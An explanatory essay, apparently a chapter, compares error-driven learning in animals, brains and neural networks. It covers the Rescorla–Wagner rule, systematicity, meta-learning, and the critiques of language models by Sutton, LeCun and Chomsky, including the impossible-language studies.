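- Vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in it. Only cues present on the trial change.
- λ is the strength that the outcome can support, here 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock.
- ΣVⱼ adds up the strengths of all the cues present, which gives the animal's prediction.
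- α and β are learning rates between 0 and 1, which depend on the cue and the outcome.

Suppose αβ is 0.5 and both associations start at 0.

| Trial | Prediction | Error | Light afterwards | Sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light, then shock | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Light and sound, then shock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two cues together now predict the shock exactly, so another trial like the second would change nothing. If the rat had started with many trials with the light alone, the light's strength would have been close to 1 and almost no error would have remained, so the rat would have learned little about the sound, as Kamin found.

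A linear network learns in the same way. Let each input xᵢ be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and let the network predict v = Σwᵢxᵢ. The slope of the squared error (λ − v)² with respect to the weight wᵢ is −2(λ − v)xᵢ. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent therefore changes the weight by 0.5(λ − v)xᵢ, as in the table. This is the same calculation that fitted a line to three points. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes the network's rule as mathematically equivalent to linear regression, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule as a close relative with extra parameters.

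So regression describes some animal learning well, but it doesn't fully explain even conditioning. If the shocks stop, the rule reduces the light's strength to 0. But animals that have stopped reacting to a signal often start again after a rest, so they can't simply have lost the association.

### "John loves Mary"

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that association could not explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". The ideas of John, loving and Mary are linked in the same way in both cases, so the links alone don't distinguish the two thoughts. A system of symbols builds each thought by putting the two names into "__ loves __", and the order of the names distinguishes the thoughts. A system that can build one of them can normally build the other.

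Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Someone could speak it perfectly from a list of the four, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation for that kind of pattern. They allowed that a network could behave systematically by implementing symbols, so their argument is about what explains human thought and doesn't imply that a network can't be intelligent.

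One associationist answer is that the structure comes from outside the mind. In *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, Clatterbuck reads Hume as giving this answer, with public language supplying the structure that association lacks. The idea fits language models fairly well, since they learn from sentences that people have already structured.

Another answer is that networks can acquire systematic habits through practice. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested this with an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "lug" for blue. Other words were instructions. "Fep" repeated the circle before it three times, and "kiki" swapped whatever stood on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10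 new phrases.

Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated rules. The input included the examples, so the network had to work out each task's rules without changing its weights. They call this meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the rules | 80.7% | 82.4% |
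| The same, for outputs longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The network made no errors when it always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling randomly from its probabilities. The close match in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately trained the network on human-like errors at about the rate people made them. On two standard tests, the same method reduced errors in using new words to below 1%. But it failed every time on longer sequences and unfamiliar sentence structures from those tests, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method doesn't extend to tasks unlike those in training.

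Critics found that even the network's success was narrow. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, calculated that 179 of the 200 test tasks combined the same operations as some training task, under different names. On the worst of the tasks they re-ran, the network answered 41% of the questions correctly. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested 100 new phrases in the language that people had learned, with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the phrases right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. The rules in its training had produced between two and eight circles, and it could not learn a rule that repeated something nine times or only once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn such a rule afterwards, even though its training had included rules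 of lengths three and five.

They didn't give people these harder tests, but it is hard to believe that anyone who had learned "three times" and "five times" would be baffled by "four times". The network had learned a set of practised skills and failed on tasks that fell between them. This is strong evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, but weak evidence about large language models, which have had millions of times as much varied practice. GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but it is an old model by 2026 standards.

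### One method for many tasks

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, draws a more favourable lesson from the record of AI. He begins with supervised learning, in which every training input comes with a target output. It seems to suit only narrow tasks, such as labelling photographs of cats, but researchers have found ways to turn very different tasks into versions of it:

- For language, the text itself supplies the targets, as in pretraining.
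- For generating images, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. The finished network can start with pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left.
- For chess, the result comes only at the end, so a program learns to predict the result from each position, using its own later estimate as the target. If it puts its chances at 0.5 now and at 0.7 a move later, it raises the first estimate. This is temporal-difference learning.

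Rothschild points out that almost any task can be described as supervised learning, so the description alone means little. The important fact is that networks could learn the tasks in this form.

He thinks this supports a modest associationism. Associationists believed that a single gradual process of correcting errors could produce many different abilities. Critics replied that no such process was powerful enough, which is no longer plausible. But today's networks depend on designs that no associationist imagined, such as the attention mechanism in transformers. And the success of one learning method in many fields doesn't show that people are born without special preparation for some of them.

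Rothschild also distinguishes learning from its result: "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist." For example, the network that learned by correcting its errors bit by bit ended up adding on a clock face. So even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that thinking isn't association, people could have learned to think by an associative process.

All this is conditional, as Rothschild says, on AI being a useful model of human learning. That depends on what brains do.

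### The brain as a predictor

The best evidence that brains compute prediction errors comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger. Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and hardly reacted to the juice, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped when it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matched the error in temporal-difference learning, which is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for an expected one, and negative for a missing one.

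Some neuroscientists dispute this interpretation. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine activity better fits a process that works backward from a reward to its cause. Even on the standard interpretation, dopamine mainly signals how good an outcome was. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight, and nobody has shown that brains do anything equivalent.

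A more ambitious theory, predictive processing, holds that the whole brain predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. The next input is the target, much as the next token is for a language model. Brains do react more strongly to an unexpected sound than to an expected one, but this could be partly because repetition weakens neurons' responses. Critics also ask why a creature that wanted to avoid surprises wouldn't sit in a dark room, where nothing happens. Defenders answer that animals expect to be fed and warm, so hunger would soon surprise them. This answer saves the theory by treating a need as a prediction, but it also makes it harder to say what evidence could count against the theory.

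In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein explicitly compared brains to large neural networks. They argued that both fit an enormous number of parameters to an enormous number of examples, rather than searching for the simple rules behind them, and handle new cases by interpolation. They compared this process to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without understanding anything. They did not claim that it explains all human thought, and they treated deliberate reasoning as built on top of it.

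Their account is plausible for recognising faces, since most people see many of them. It is less plausible for things people learn from few examples. Susan Carey showed children two trays and asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one". All of them picked the right tray, and in later tests more than half still remembered which colour "chromium" meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks can also learn to pick up a word from a single use, but only after training on that task.

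### What brains start with

Biological neurons also differ from the units of an artificial network. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that the branches of a single human neuron could compute exclusive-or, which a single perceptron unit cannot do. A year later David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed simulated neuron from the cortex. Counting each artificial unit as a neuron is therefore misleading when comparing the sizes of networks and brains. But this doesn't show that brains can do something networks can't, because if each neuron works like a small network, the whole brain is still a network.

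Inborn structure is a more serious difference. Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes rather than to clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Genes can also affect what an animal learns. John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water together with a light and a noise. Rats that then became sick avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that received shocks did the opposite. A learner with no built-in preferences would have treated the two kinds of cue alike.

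The difference in how much data people and models need is largest for language. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as much. Children may need fewer words partly because they have inborn help and partly because they also see, touch and act. Language models also learn far more facts than any child, so not all of their training text goes toward learning to speak. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have trained small models on at most 100 million words, and the best learn a good deal of English grammar but don't acquire a teenager's general competence. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this inefficiency would count against the models, though the comparison would also have to allow for what evolution has given the child.

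### Goals and experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, giving squirrels, which don't go to school, as an example.

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks an animal develops it by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say in some situation, rather than what would happen if it acted, because pretraining gives it no actions to take. It also has no goal that would make one answer better than another, since predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. Once the model is in use, an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change its weights. Sutton concludes that imitating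 people is a poor foundation, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

Sutton objects to where the targets for learning come from, not to regression itself. Temporal-difference learning, which he helped to develop, also adjusts parameters to bring predictions closer to targets. Rothschild agrees that labelled examples don't occur in nature, but suggests that animals make their own by treating what happens next as the right answer.

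Patel replied that imitation could still be a good start, with reinforcement learning supplying goals and experience later. Later results partly support him. Models trained first on text and then by reinforcement now solve hard mathematical problems, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them, which is learning from experience in any ordinary sense. But Astra's weights didn't change as it played, so its discoveries lasted only as long as its notes and the text it could still read. Sutton is right that animals are different, because learning permanently changes an animal. The lack of such lasting change could be a handicap in a job that takes years to master.

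### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has other reasons for thinking that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence. The first is that text contains too little information about the world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That adds up to over 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. On this view, children learn from more data than language models do, and from a different kind of data.

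The number of bytes is a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so at least the visual data isn't essential. LeCun has previously underestimated how much can be learned from text. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Physical tasks, such as clearing a table, are much harder than answering these questions.

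LeCun's second argument is that errors build up. If each token has a small chance of introducing an error that can't be corrected, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. The same arithmetic applies to the Tower of Hanoi, but it no longer applies once the model or a proof checker can catch mistakes.

LeCun's third argument is that intelligent action requires planning with a model of the world, and that predicting every detail is the wrong way to learn one. For example, nobody can or needs to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. He therefore proposes networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next and choose actions by predicting their results. This may well be a better method for robots, but these networks would also learn by gradient descent on a measure of error, so LeCun, like Sutton, is recommending a different form of regression.

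### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky's objection goes further, because it would apply however well the models performed. In a 2023 newspaper essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he argued that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well, and so can't explain why people have the languages they do. In every known human language, grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases. No language forms a negative by putting "not" after the third word of the sentence. Chomsky takes this as a sign that children are born expecting rules based on phrases.

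Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. They shuffled the words in some versions, and in another they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four words after the verb. They measured success by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, and had the most trouble with random shuffles.

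Later studies disagree about what this shows:

- *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models often learn impossible languages just as well, and that the difficult ones are merely more complex or random.
- *Anything Goes?* (2025) compares several languages and reports no clean separation between all the real ones and all the impossible ones.
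- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models often do better on the impossible versions.
- *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports a difference in favour of natural language.

Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is too strong, since some impossible languages are clearly harder for models to learn. But the languages that are hard for models don't seem to be the same ones that are impossible for people. A general bias toward simple patterns and links between nearby words could explain most of the differences in these experiments.

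People can learn impossible rules too. In an experiment published in 2003, German speakers mastered both real rules of Italian and Japanese and invented rules that depended on counting words. As they improved, activity in a brain area important for language rose for the real rules and fell for the invented ones, which suggests that they were treating the invented rules as a puzzle.

### Different from people, or unintelligent?

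If language models learn possible and impossible languages in the same way, they are a poor theory of how children learn to speak, but it doesn't follow that they are unintelligent. We would hardly consider a person less intelligent for speaking an impossible language fluently. Similarly, a machine could think well without explaining why human thought is systematic, the question Fodor and Pylyshyn raised.

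Other differences matter more because they affect what a system can do. Needing vast amounts of text is a weakness in any field where little text exists, and forgetting each day's lessons is a weakness in most jobs. These weaknesses are reasons to call a system less intelligent in some respects, and would be even if people shared them. Merely differing from people is not a reason to call a system less intelligent, as Block's Martians illustrate.

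The comparison also gives defenders less support than they sometimes claim. Like the argument from physical laws, it works only as a rebuttal. The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes rats at least as well as it describes people, and rats cannot prove theorems, so a learner can fit the rule and still lack human reasoning abilities.
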